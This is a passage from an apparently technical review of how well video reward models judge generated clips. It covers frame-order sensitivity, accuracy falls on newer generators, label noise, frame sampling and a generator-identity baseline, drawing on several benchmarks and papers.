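Li and colleagues' training experiment provides more direct evidence. They continued training VideoReward on 160,000 of their constructed pairs, which raised its accuracy on reordered frames from 60.8% to 89.5%. Its overall accuracy barely changed on VideoGen-RewardBench, from 73.2% to 73.3%, and fell on GenAI-Bench, from 69.9% to 68.2%. Accuracy did rise on VBench-2.0, another set of human comparisons, from 56.3% to 63.5%, but they attribute that gain to how the model ranked particular generators.

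One objection is that reordered clips don't resemble real generator errors. Reordering segments creates sudden jumps, whereas a generator is more likely to produce a continuous clip with incorrect movement. Li and colleagues require a modified clip to look like something a generator could produce, but their human checks cover only whether people notice the change and whether other properties stay the same. A reward model trained on ordinary generated clips might fail on the jumps because its training data contained none, yet still catch the errors that generators make.

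VideoReward's 84.7% on regenerated motion gives the objection some support, since regenerated motion is closer to a natural generator error, although flaws in single frames may have inflated that figure. But real generators do have trouble with order. The Wan2.2 5B generator scored only 19.9% on VBench-2.0's test of whether motions follow the order in the prompt, and 17.1% after training with VideoReward. In some of those failures, actions may be missing rather than out of order, and a reward model could detect a missing action without tracking time. The reordered clips are therefore strong evidence that reward models make little use of frame order, but weaker evidence about how many real motion errors they miss.

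VideoGen-RewardBench's separate labels for each dimension could help researchers test how well a reward model judges motion. They could select the pairs in which raters called visual quality and text alignment ties but chose a winner on motion. These clips contain real generator errors, and the model would have fewer other differences to rely on, so its accuracy on these pairs would measure its judgment of motion better than its accuracy on overall preference would.

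## How far accuracy falls on newer generators

The fall in a reward model's accuracy is its accuracy on clips from familiar generators minus its accuracy on clips from newer ones. For example, if it picks the preferred clip in 72% of familiar pairs and 65% of newer pairs, the fall is 7 percentage points. To be sure that the generators caused the fall, both tests would need to use the same prompts, raters, labelling rule and tie rule, and their pairs would need to be equally hard for people to judge. Each of the main published tests fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

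Researchers can also train one copy of a reward model on clips from older generators and another on clips from newer ones, then test both on the same pairs of newer clips. Because the pairs are the same, the difference in the two copies' accuracy is a cleaner measure of the effect of unfamiliarity with newer generators.

### From older clips to newer ones

Liu and colleagues drew attention to the problem in January 2025 by testing four reward models on GenAI-Bench, whose clips mostly come from pre-Sora generators, and VideoGen-RewardBench, whose clips all come from later ones. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, excluding pairs that people rated as ties.

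| Model | GenAI-Bench (older) | VideoGen-RewardBench (newer) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.69 | 50.22 | −21.47 |
| VisionReward | 72.41 | 67.59 | −4.82 |
| LiFT | 58.39 | 57.26 | −1.13 |
| VideoReward | 72.89 | 73.59 | +0.70 |

Reward models trained on older clips generally lost more accuracy on newer generators. VideoScore was trained mostly on pre-Sora clips, and its accuracy fell to chance. VisionReward was trained on a mixture of clips from pre-Sora generators and more recent open-source ones, and it lost about 5 points. VideoReward was trained mostly on clips from later generators and lost no accuracy. LiFT's accuracy could not fall much because it was already close to chance on the older clips.

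The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, raters and clip lengths. But VideoReward did not lose accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, which suggests that the benchmark is not simply harder.

VideoReward's GenAI-Bench figure uses only its text-alignment score. But Li and colleagues, who apparently used all three of its scores, also found it more accurate on the newer clips. VideoScore and VisionReward were less accurate on those clips in both papers.

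VideoScore's training on ratings of single clips probably doesn't explain its drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained a version of VideoReward on ratings, and its accuracy fell only about 1 point, from 71.13% on GenAI-Bench to 70.16% on VideoGen-RewardBench.

### A second measurement with nine models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published results for nine reward models on the same two benchmarks. They also tested the models on VBench-2.0, where people compared clips from Kling, Sora, HunyuanVideo and CogVideo on particular quality dimensions. These figures exclude pairs that either the human raters or the reward model judged to be ties.

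| Model | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench | Change | VBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 80.8 | 74.5 | −6.3 | 63.4 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 80.5 | 77.5 | −3.0 | 63.3 |
| PickScore | 74.1 | 62.6 | −11.5 | 57.4 |
| VisionReward | 73.8 | 69.0 | −4.8 | 63.3 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 71.5 | 57.4 | −14.1 | 66.2 |
| VideoScore v1 | 70.4 | 61.1 | −9.3 | 66.2 |
| VideoReward | 69.9 | 73.2 | +3.3 | 50.6 |
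| VideoScore2 | 68.5 | 67.7 | −0.8 | 53.5 |
| LiFT | 50.7 | 56.8 | +6.1 | 58.9 |

Seven of the nine models are less accurate on VideoGen-RewardBench than on GenAI-Bench, and the median change is a drop of 4.8 points. VisionReward drops 4.8 points in both papers. GenAI-Bench has only 1,270 decided pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and the smallest changes could be due to chance.

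PickScore's 11.5-point drop is harder to attribute to unfamiliar video generators, because PickScore is an image model trained without any video, so every generator in both benchmarks is new to it. Its training images date from 2023 or earlier and may look more like frames from the older clips. If that resemblance doesn't explain the drop, other differences between the benchmarks must, and those could have lowered VideoScore's accuracy too.

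VR-Thinker's results also suggest that the generators used to make the training clips are only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues report 82.3% accuracy on GenAI-Bench and 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench, a fall of 1.8 points. VR-Thinker was trained mostly on the same pairs as VideoReward, but it is at least 9 points more accurate on the older clips in GenAI-Bench. Its larger base model, with 7 billion parameters to VideoReward's 2 billion, may make it more accurate on clips unlike those in its training data.

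Different models lose the most accuracy on VBench-2.0. The two VideoScore versions score only 4 to 5 points lower than on GenAI-Bench and tie for first place, while the two UnifiedReward models score about 17 points lower. VideoReward comes last, partly because it underrates two generators that were missing from its training data. VBench-2.0 tests something slightly different, since its labels cover particular dimensions instead of overall preference. Even so, a model that seems to generalise badly on one set of newer clips can do comparatively well on another, so no single number describes how much accuracy a reward model loses.

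### Conflicting results for VideoScore

The papers by Liu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both report that VideoScore scores between 70.4% and 71.7% on GenAI-Bench, but their results on VideoGen-RewardBench differ. In the paper by Liu and colleagues, VideoScore falls 21 points to 50.2%. In the paper by Li and colleagues, version 1 falls 9 points to 61.1%, and version 1.1 falls 14 points to 57.4%.

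VideoScore's results probably differ between the two papers because the teams ran it differently. Different test labels are an unlikely cause, because the papers report similar scores for other models on VideoGen-RewardBench. The scores differ by about half a point or less for VideoReward and LiFT, and by 1.4 points for VisionReward.

The disagreement may be partly due to the model version, which Liu and colleagues don't state. If they used version 1.1, the disagreement shrinks from 10.9 points to 7.2. Their GenAI-Bench figure of 71.69% is slightly closer to version 1.1's 71.5% than to version 1's 70.4%.

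Ties don't seem to explain the rest of the gap. If one team dropped VideoScore's ties and the other counted them as wrong, version 1.1 would have to tie on about 12.5% of decided pairs to bring 57.4% down to 50.2%. It tied on only 5% of pairs in IsoVRBench, even though the two clips there are often nearly identical. Counting ties as wrong should also have lowered VideoScore's accuracy on GenAI-Bench, but the two teams' results agree there.

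The number of frames is a more promising explanation. Li and colleagues gave VideoScore 48 frames from a five-second clip in their own benchmark. Liu and colleagues give a frame rate and resolution only for VideoReward. If they gave VideoScore far fewer frames, it would miss little in GenAI-Bench's two-second clips but could miss much of the motion in clips two or three times as long. Shrinking the frames could also lose more detail in the newer clips, which have higher resolutions.

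A processing error, such as matching scores to the wrong clips, could also explain why VideoScore did about as well as random scores on all four of VideoGen-RewardBench's labels. There is no direct evidence of such an error, and a real failure on newer clips could produce the same results.

Other results make a complete failure less likely. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong et al., 2025) tested VideoScore on clips from Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0, all released after VideoGen-RewardBench. Version 1 was 67.1% accurate and version 1.1 was 68.7% accurate at distinguishing clips with realistic physics and undistorted subjects from clips without them. VideoScore's 66.2% on VBench-2.0 is also well above chance. A fall of 9 to 14 points is therefore more credible than one of 21, but it is still larger than the fall for any other video-trained model in the comparison.

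### Changing the training generators

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to a controlled test in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*. They built a reward model from the first eight blocks of the generator Wan2.1. It judges one clip at a time and predicts whether people would label it good or bad. It scores the clip's latents, the compressed data that a generator decodes into finished frames, and can score them at any stage while the generator is still removing noise.

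The team trained one version of the model on about 23,500 Wan2.1 clips of people and another on clips from HunyuanVideo and Veo 3. They then tested both versions on the same set of HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 clips. Noise levels range from 0 (a finished clip) to 1 (pure noise).

| Noise level | Trained on HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 | Trained on Wan2.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 77% | 70% | 7 |
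| 0.2 to 0.4 | 86% | 72% | 14 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 89% | 73% | 16 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 89% | 76% | 13 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Average | 85.6% | 74.4% | 11.2 |

The version trained on unfamiliar generators is 11.2 points less accurate on average. It reached 84.2% on held-out Wan2.1 clips and was 9.8 points less accurate on the other generators' clips. Mi and colleagues describe the result as strong transfer, which is fair in that the model kept much of its accuracy without any examples from the test generators.

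However, the labels differed somewhat between generators. A Wan2.1 clip counted as good only if annotators approved both its physics and its subjects' bodies, and as bad only if both failed. The HunyuanVideo and Veo 3 labels covered mainly distorted bodies. This difference in labeling could explain some of the 11-point gap. The gap may also have a wide margin of error, because every accuracy at a single noise level is a whole percentage, which suggests a test set of only about 100 clips. HunyuanVideo is also slightly older than Wan2.1, so the test shows how accuracy changes on unfamiliar generators more than on newer ones.

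The same paper reports a test of VideoReward on Wan2.1, a generator released several months after VideoReward's newest training clips. VideoReward's motion score sorted the Wan2.1 clips into good and bad with 78.8% accuracy, about 5 points below the model trained on Wan2.1. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the test clips and had already removed the clips of middling quality. It does suggest that the motion score still worked on a newer generator.

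### A test with newer generators and new prompts

Lian and colleagues compared accuracy on familiar and newer generators with a much larger dataset. Annotators marked 250,000 in-house clips and 50,000 clips from Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0 as pass or fail on each quality dimension. The team trained its reward model, SoliReward, only on the in-house clips. The model is correct when it gives a clip that passed a higher score than one that failed. The two clips in a training pair could come from different prompts.

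The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out in-house clips and on clips from the other generators. VideoPhy is designed to judge physical realism. The paper also tested LiFT and UnifiedReward, but they produced many ties, which makes their figures hard to compare.

| Model | Physics and deformation, in-house | Physics and deformation, other generators | Text alignment, in-house | Text alignment, other generators |
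|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoliReward | 78.48 | 80.08 | 79.02 | 60.25 |
| VideoReward | 54.40 | 71.60 | 49.50 | 49.14 |
| VideoScore v1 | 62.30 | 67.09 | 52.75 | 54.05 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 60.20 | 68.65 | 51.20 | 53.36 |
| VideoPhy | 67.35 | 65.10 | 54.85 | 60.52 |
| VisionReward | 58.45 | 50.75 | 30.75 | 22.24 |

On physics and deformation, SoliReward's accuracy does not fall. However, the newer set may contain easier pairs, which could hide a small fall. Three of the five other models do better on the newer clips, although they learned from neither set, and the five models gain 4 points on average. That average is only a rough correction for difficulty, because the individual changes range from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 17.

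SoliReward's text alignment accuracy falls by 19 points on newer generators. Harder pairs probably didn't cause this drop, since VideoPhy and both VideoScore versions improve and VideoReward stays at chance. VisionReward also gets worse, but many of its scores on this task are tied.

New prompts may account for part of the fall. The training and in-house test clips come from only 20,000 prompts, or about 15 clips per prompt, and Lian and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test prompts out of training. If the two sets share prompts, SoliReward could have learned which prompts generators usually get wrong and predicted many of the in-house test failures largely from the prompt. That would help less with the newer generators, which were tested on separate prompts.

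Larger models lost less text-alignment accuracy on the newer clips, falling 19.0 points with 1 billion parameters, 15.6 with 8 billion and 13.5 with 14 billion. In-house accuracy varied little with model size, staying between 77.5% and 79.0%, so a developer who tested only on familiar clips would have missed most of the benefit of a larger model. The 8-billion model has the same in-house accuracies as SoliReward in the main results table above, but it scores 63.46% instead of 60.25% for text alignment on the newer clips, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

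### Whether accuracy on unfamiliar clips predicts training results

Lian and colleagues argue that accuracy on clips from unfamiliar generators predicts better than in-house accuracy how well a reward model will train a generator. This is plausible because a generator in training starts to make clips unlike those the reward model learned from.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that compares two outputs for the same prompt. Its score is the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other. The team built versions with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and found that larger reward models produced better generators. They trained both image and video generators, but their evidence that a reward model's out-of-domain accuracy predicts generator quality comes from images. That relationship may not hold for video, where a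 reward model also has to judge motion.

Reward model size also confounds such comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that larger reward models still gave varied scores late in training, which they interpret as a sign that the generator hadn't learned to exploit them. A larger reward model could therefore train a better generator because it is harder to exploit, even if its accuracy on unfamiliar clips made no difference.

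SoliReward shows that a reward model's accuracy on in-house clips can be a poor guide to its accuracy on clips from newer generators. It compared reward models built from Qwen2.5-VL-3B that differed only in how they extracted the score. The model that used the probability of the word "yes" was 75.5% accurate on in-house physics and deformation pairs, and the one that combined information from several layers was 73.7% accurate. On the newer generators' clips, the "yes" model dropped to 40.8% because its scores had collapsed to a few values, while the multi-layer model reached 76.4%.

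The link between accuracy and training results is less clear. The team used reward models to train HunyuanVideo and measured how realistic the people in its videos were with VBench-2.0's automatic score. The score was 0.843 before training, 0.870 after training with VideoReward's motion score and 0.900 after training with SoliReward. VideoReward was only 54.4% accurate on the in-house physics and deformation pairs but 71.6% accurate on the newer clips, so the newer clips gave the better indication that it would be useful. But SoliReward is more accurate than VideoReward on both sets, so either set would have predicted which one would lead to the higher score.

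Two reward models with almost the same accuracy can also give different results when used to train a generator. Adding a second training objective to SoliReward lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.32%, apparently on in-house clips, but the score of the generator trained with it fell from 0.900 to 0.883. Lian and colleagues attribute this to smaller score gaps between good and bad clips. They don't report the altered version's accuracy on newer clips, so it's unclear whether that accuracy would have predicted the generator's lower score.

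Li and colleagues trained three generators, and human comparisons of them provide some evidence from video. The team used VideoReward and two reward models of its own. IsoVRM-VR is VideoReward trained further on constructed pairs, and IsoVRM-Q2 was trained on those pairs alone. The VBench-2.0 figures here cover a larger set of 11,029 pairs.

| Reward model | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench | VBench-2.0 | Trained generator's wins with human raters |
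|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.2% | 69.9% | 56.3% | 43.3% |
| IsoVRM-VR | 73.3% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 60.1% | 55.4% |

IsoVRM-Q2 has the lowest accuracy of the three reward models on both VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, yet people most often preferred the generator trained with it. Accuracy on VBench-2.0, which includes two generators that were new to VideoReward, agrees with human preferences in ranking VideoReward last. It wrongly ranks IsoVRM-VR above IsoVRM-Q2, but people preferred IsoVRM-Q2's generator to IsoVRM-VR's in only 54.6% of direct comparisons. These results fit the claim that accuracy on unfamiliar generators better predicts which reward model will train the preferred generator, but three reward models are too few to establish it.

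## Unfamiliar clips and closer pairs as causes of the fall

A reward model's accuracy can fall on newer generators for two reasons. The clips may be unlike its training clips, with a higher resolution, a longer duration or different kinds of error. Or the two clips in each pair may be closer in quality, which makes them harder for anyone to rank. Retraining on newer clips should help with unfamiliar clips, but it would help much less with closer pairs, because people often disagree about which clip is better.

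Overall accuracy can't separate the two causes, as these invented figures show:

| Test clips | Pairs with a wide quality gap | Accuracy on wide gaps | Accuracy on narrow gaps | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old generators | 60% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| New generators, closer pairs | 30% | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| New generators, unfamiliar clips | 60% | 80% | 52.5% | 69% |

Both changes lower overall accuracy by 9 points. But unfamiliar clips should lower accuracy even when one clip is obviously better, and should affect models with the oldest training data most. Closer pairs should lower every model's overall accuracy and make human raters disagree more often, but accuracy on pairs with the same quality gap should stay the same.

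### Training on short, low-resolution clips

Liu and colleagues argue that accuracy falls because the clips are unfamiliar to the reward models. Early preference datasets contain short, low-resolution clips with many visible flaws, while newer generators make longer and sharper clips with smoother motion. A reward model trained on the early clips may therefore miss fine detail and motion that develops over several seconds. It may also penalise too heavily the glitches that newer generators have largely removed.

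| Clips | Used for | Resolution (pixels) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoFeedback | Training VideoScore | 256 × 256 to 576 × 1024 | 1–3 s |
| LiFT-HRA | Training LiFT | 480 × 720 | 6 s |
| VideoReward's training set | Training VideoReward | 384 × 672 to 768 × 1408 | 3–6 s |
| GenAI-Bench | Testing | Mostly about 320 × 512 | 2–2.5 s |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Testing | 480 × 720 to 576 × 1024 | 4–6 s |

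VideoScore fits the argument on length, since all its training clips are shorter than any clip in VideoGen-RewardBench. The resolutions overlap, however. LiFT fits less well. Its training clips match the newer benchmark in both resolution and length, yet it is only about 57% accurate there. (The same paper elsewhere gives the length of LiFT's training clips as 2 seconds, so that entry is uncertain.)

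The evidence supports only part of the argument. The table shows how the datasets differ, and the benchmark results show that VideoScore and VisionReward are less accurate on the newer clips. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether missed detail or over-penalised glitches cause the errors. Testing this would require training copies of one model on clips that differ only in resolution, length or type of flaw. They also didn't separately test their claim that the early datasets no longer reflect what people prefer.

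They report that higher resolution and more frames generally improved VideoReward, but this result concerns how much of each clip the model receives. VideoReward shrinks each frame to about the area of a 448 × 448 pixel image, which leaves 34% to 58% of the pixels in a VideoGen-RewardBench frame. Even a model trained on sharp clips can therefore miss fine detail.

IsoVRBench's stuttering clips partly test the claim about glitches. A model that penalised glitches too heavily should score the smooth original higher, but VideoScore v1.1 scored the stuttering version higher in 60% of pairs, excluding ties. This is evidence against the claim for stuttering, but perhaps not for flicker. Repeated frames don't flicker, so a model that had learned to penalise flicker might score them higher.

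The 11-point gap between Mi and colleagues' two reward models on the same clips is still the best evidence that unfamiliar clips matter, although differences in labelling may explain some of the gap.

### Accuracy by size of the human score gap

WorldRewardBench shows that accuracy is much lower when human raters give two clips similar scores. Its raters scored each clip from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues found that a pairwise judge was right on 89.1% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 points or less.

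The judge may be doing better than guessing on the close pairs, even though it scored only 47.5%. Pairs with a gap under 0.1 count as human ties, and it is unclear whether the 47.5% includes them. If a quarter of the close pairs were ties and the judge never predicted a tie, it would need to be right on 63% of the other pairs to score 47.5%.

The mix of wide and narrow gaps can change overall accuracy by several points. Wu and colleagues removed easy pairs, which cut the share with a gap above 1.5 from 36% to 22%. Their Qwen3.5-27B judge scored 67.7% on the remaining pairs with ties included. If the 89.1% comes from the same judge, that judge was right on about 62% of pairs with a gap of up to 1.5 and would have scored about 71.6% on the original mix. Removing easy pairs would then have lowered its accuracy by about 4 points with no change in generators, raters or judge. VisionReward's accuracy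 fell by only slightly more between GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench.

Li and colleagues widened the quality gap between paired clips by cutting the worse clip's denoising steps from 16 to 8, while keeping the prompt, the random seed and the better clip the same. This made eight of the nine reward models 7.4 to 14.2 percentage points more accurate. The exception was LiFT, whose accuracy fell from 53.8% to 48.0%.

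The reward models' accuracies also differed more when the gap between paired clips was wider, ranging from 53.8% to 69.2% with 16 steps and from 48.0% to 83.4% with 8 steps. VideoReward overtook UnifiedReward-Flex, and VideoScore v1.1 overtook PickScore. A benchmark full of close pairs can therefore make reward models look more alike than they are and change their ranking.

A wider gap between two clips doesn't always make reward models more accurate. Li and colleagues treat the 1.3-billion-parameter generator in IsoVRBench as the weakest, yet eight of the nine reward models were 2.7 to 13.7 points less accurate on pairs that included its clips than on pairs that included clips from the 5-billion-parameter generator. The kind of difference between two clips must matter as well as its size.

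### Whether newer pairs are closer

Closer pairs can explain a fall in accuracy only if the newer test contains more of them. Limited evidence suggests that VideoGen-RewardBench, the newer test, contains fewer close pairs than GenAI-Bench. People called about a third of the pairs in GenAI-Bench ties, but only about a fifth of those in VideoGen-RewardBench. This doesn't prove that the newer test has fewer close pairs, because the website visitors who judged GenAI-Bench and the trained annotators who judged VideoGen-RewardBench may use "tie" differently.

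Closer pairs also can't easily explain why models' scores changed by such different amounts. In Li and colleagues' results, VideoScore v1 lost 9.3 points between the two benchmarks while VideoReward gained 3.3, though both judged essentially the same pairs. Closer pairs can affect some models more than others, but in the denoising test, the gains of the eight models that improved differed by at most 7 points. The changes for VideoScore and VideoReward differed by 12.6 points, so differences in training data or in how the researchers ran the models probably contributed.

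VideoReward's steady accuracy doesn't rule out closer pairs as a cause of the fall either. The newer benchmark resembles VideoReward's training data more than the older one does, which could have offset any accuracy lost to closer pairs.

The gap between recent generators depends heavily on which ones a benchmark compares. In *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people compared clips, mostly made in March 2026, from six generators. Their ratings imply that Veo 3.1 Fast beats Kling 2.6 Pro in only about 56% of votes, but beats the much smaller Wan 2.1 1.3B in about 82%. A benchmark limited to the leading generators would therefore contain many close pairs, and adding small open-source models would give it many easy ones.

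### Results on WorldRewardBench

WorldRewardBench tests judges on clips from recent generators such as Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 Fast. Wu and colleagues asked general vision-language models to compare two clips, using instructions similar to the annotators'. "Thinking" models reason before they answer. The last column covers tasks in which a clip must preserve or change information such as text, numbers or charts.

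| Pairwise judge | Ties included | Ties excluded | Information tasks, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 67.14% | 74.35% | 61.76% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking | 67.74% | 73.05% | 65.32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, no thinking | 66.89% | 72.07% | 65.22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.04% | 71.36% | 63.68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.39% | 62.99% | 58.10% |

The "ties excluded" figures seem to leave out pairs that the judge called a tie, as well as those that the raters did. If GPT-5.4 had been right on 71.36% of all 5,410 decided pairs, its correct answers on those pairs alone would exceed the total implied by its ties-included figure for the whole benchmark. The same is true of Gemini. The ties-excluded figures therefore favour judges that call a tie when a pair is difficult.

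Qwen3.5-27B was less accurate when it scored each clip separately (67.63% without ties) than when it saw both together (73.05%). Wu and colleagues also tried three separate calls, one for each quality dimension, so that a clip's looks would have less influence on its reasoning score. The scores became less correlated, but accuracy fell to 64.64%. They say accuracy fell because human raters' scores for the three dimensions are also correlated.

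These results don't show how far the accuracy of specialised reward models falls on such generators, because Wu and colleagues didn't test any. VideoReward, VisionReward and VideoScore could do better or worse than the general judges. The 74.35% isn't directly comparable with VideoReward's 73.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench, since the tasks, labelling rules and mix of quality gaps between paired clips all differ.

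### Clip length and the frame budget

Longer clips create a problem unrelated to training data or close pairs. If a judge receives eight frames from every clip, they are about 0.6 seconds apart in a 5-second clip and 1.5 seconds apart in a 12-second one. The frames from the longer clip cover more events but show less of how each one unfolds.

Wu and colleagues think this distorted their ranking of generators. Human raters put Seedance 2.0 first and the 8- and 12-second versions of Sora 2 fifth and sixth. The pairwise judge put the two Sora versions first and second, and Seedance third. Wu and colleagues say the judge treated the extra events in the Sora clips as evidence of better reasoning and missed Seedance's smoother and more physically accurate motion.

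The ranking error is large. The ratings imply that people preferred Seedance to the 8-second Sora in about 88% of comparisons that weren't ties, while the judge preferred it in about 44%. An 88% preference suggests that most of these pairs weren't close, although Wu and colleagues also blame close pairs, which they say often involve these generators.

They didn't rerun the ranking with frames spaced equally in time, so the frame budget is a plausible but untested explanation. (They describe the budget as eight frames but list about ten for the Qwen judges in their main results.) When they gave Qwen3.5-27B four frames per second, its overall accuracy without ties was 72.30%, slightly below the 73.05% it reached with about ten frames per clip. More frames might still have helped on the Sora pairs, which are a small part of the benchmark.

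Liu and colleagues found that sampling frames at a fixed interval led to better judgments of motion than taking a fixed number of frames, especially when clips differed in length. At VideoReward's two frames per second, a 12-second clip supplies 24 frames, which is more than some other models can accept. In Li and colleagues' tests, using more than 16 frames pushed the prompt out of LiFT's input, so LiFT gave every clip the top score. VideoScore2 failed to finish its answer on half the clips. For these models, longer clips could lower accuracy even if their content were familiar.

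### How label noise limits accuracy

Raters' mistakes and disagreements put a ceiling on measured accuracy. Suppose a share q of labels names the wrong clip, and these errors are unrelated to the model's own. A model with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

With a true accuracy of 90% and q = 0.15, the measured accuracy is 76.5% + 1.5% = 78%. A perfect model would score 85%. Noise also multiplies differences between models by 1 − 2q, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 7.

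More label noise can therefore make a model look less accurate. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 77% on a benchmark with q = 0.05 and 68% on one with q = 0.20. Using more raters for each pair could reduce that 9-point difference, but retraining the model on newer clips would not.

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of their error rate, q. If two raters make independent errors at the same rate, they agree on a share (1 − q)² + q² of pairs. Inbasekar and colleagues found 66.9% agreement, which implies that q is about 0.21. A perfect model would then match 79% of individual votes, or about 89% of majority votes among three raters. Their predictor, based on a vision-language model's scores for 16 quality dimensions, matched 62.6% of held-out votes, which implies a true accuracy of about 72% after correcting for rater errors.

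Much of this "noise" may be differences in taste. One rater, a co-author of the study, judged all 750 pairs twice and made the same choice 89.7% of the time. People seem to disagree with one another much more often than they contradict themselves. A reward model that gives each video the same score for every viewer can't match both sides of such a disagreement.

Noise also affects close pairs more. Wu and colleagues' reliability figure implies that about 6% of the variation in WorldRewardBench's averaged scores comes from differences between raters. If those scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the noise in the gap between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.36. A recorded gap of 0.25 would then favour the wrong clip roughly a quarter of the time, so even a perfect judge would score only about 76% on such pairs. A gap of 1.5 would almost never favour the wrong clip.

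### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing old and new generators on pairs with the same human score gap. They would run the same prompts through both groups of generators and have the same people rate all the clips without knowing which generator made them. They would then select equal numbers of old and new pairs at each gap size. If the fall then disappeared, closer pairs would be the likely cause. If accuracy remained lower on the new clips, even at wide gaps, unfamiliarity would be more likely.

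One group of raters should measure the gaps and another should supply the labels. If the same ratings were used for both, rating errors alone would make some gaps wide, and those errors would also affect the labels. Comparing how often raters in the second group agree on old and new pairs with the same gap would show whether people found them equally hard to judge.

Training two copies of one reward model, one on old generators and one on new ones, would test whether retraining helps. Both copies should be trained on the same number of pairs, with the same distribution of gaps. If unfamiliar clips cause the fall, the copy trained on new clips should do better on new test pairs at every gap. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference at around 75% accuracy would require about 1,200 independent decided pairs in each test group.

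A further test could show which unfamiliar feature of the new clips lowers accuracy. Researchers could reduce the clips to 320 × 512 pixels, or cut them to two seconds, and have people judge them again, since either change could alter which clip in a pair is better. If a model trained on old clips regained its accuracy on the lower-resolution clips, resolution would be the likely cause. If neither change helped, the model might be misjudging newer kinds of error.

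Liu and colleagues already have data for a smaller version of this experiment. Their annotators used one set of guidelines to rate single clips and compare pairs from both pre-Sora and later generators. Running VideoScore and VisionReward on their 13,000 validation pairs, matched by the difference between the clips' ratings, would show how much of each model's fall in accuracy remains when those differences are equal.

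## Accuracy gained by recognising the generator

A reward model can pick the preferred clip without judging the quality of either clip. If people usually prefer one generator's clips to another's, a model that recognises the stronger generator's style can choose that generator's clip every time and match the human preference on most pairs.

Suppose a benchmark has 300 decided pairs made by three generators, with 100 pairs for each pairing:

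| Pairing | Usual winner | Pairs it wins |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | 70 |
| X against Z | X | 85 |
| Y against Z | Y | 75 |

Always choosing the clip from the generator that usually wins gives the right answer for 230 of the 300 pairs, an accuracy of 76.7%. The 70 errors are all upsets, meaning pairs in which people preferred the other clip.

A second model might ignore the generators but judge clips well enough to be right on 75% of pairs of every kind. The two models look alike on the benchmark as a whole but differ greatly on parts of it:

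| Test pairs | Recognises generators | Judges clips |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 pairs | 76.7% | 75% |
| The 230 expected results | 100% | 75% |
| The 70 upsets | 0% | 75% |
| Pairs with both clips from X | 50% | 75% |

The last row matters most for training because, in reinforcement learning, all the clips in a group come from the same generator. A score based only on the generator would be the same for every clip and give no training signal.

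Training on preference pairs encourages a reward model to recognise which generator made each clip. If people prefer generator X's clips to generator Y's 70% of the time, a model can match that rate under the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula by always scoring X's clips 0.85 higher. Its average loss on those pairs is then 0.61, compared with 0.69 for equal scores, even though it has learned nothing about individual clips. Liu and colleagues always paired clips from two different generators in VideoReward's training data, so every pair contained this kind of clue.

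A clip's generator is also easy to identify. In *SAGA*, Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified the generator with a mean accuracy of 95%, in a study covering 19 generators. After learning to separate real from generated video, the classifier needed generator labels for only 0.5% of the training clips. However, it was trained to identify generators, so its success doesn't prove that reward models also do this.

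### The generator-identity baseline

Li and colleagues measured how well generator names alone predict human preferences. Their generator-identity baseline uses no video and works as follows:

1. Divide a benchmark's decided pairs into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. In the other four, count how often each generator beats each of its opponents.
3. For each pair in the part set aside, choose the generator that won more often against the other.
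4. Repeat until every part has been set aside once, then calculate the accuracy over all pairs.

The table compares the baseline with their results for reward models, in percent:

| Benchmark | Generators | Identity baseline | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 | UnifiedReward-2.0, 77.5 |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 | UnifiedReward-Flex, 80.8 |
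| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | VideoScore v1 and v1.1, 66.2 |

On VideoGen-RewardBench, eight of the nine reward models are less accurate than the baseline, and the ninth matches it. On GenAI-Bench, the two UnifiedReward models beat the baseline by more than 6 points, and PickScore matches it. On VBench-2.0, every reward model is more than 12 points less accurate than the baseline.

The baseline has an advantage because it learns each generator's win rate from the benchmark's own labels. Its accuracy shows how much a model could gain by recognising generators and knowing their win rates. A model that scores lower than the baseline may still be judging the clips themselves, as the second model does in the example above.

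The baseline also has fewer results to draw on in GenAI-Bench. Its ten generators form 45 pairings, with only about 28 decided pairs for each pairing, compared with about 318 on VideoGen-RewardBench. The baseline may therefore sometimes pick the less preferred generator in a pairing, which would lower its accuracy.

### Overrated and underrated generators on VBench-2.0

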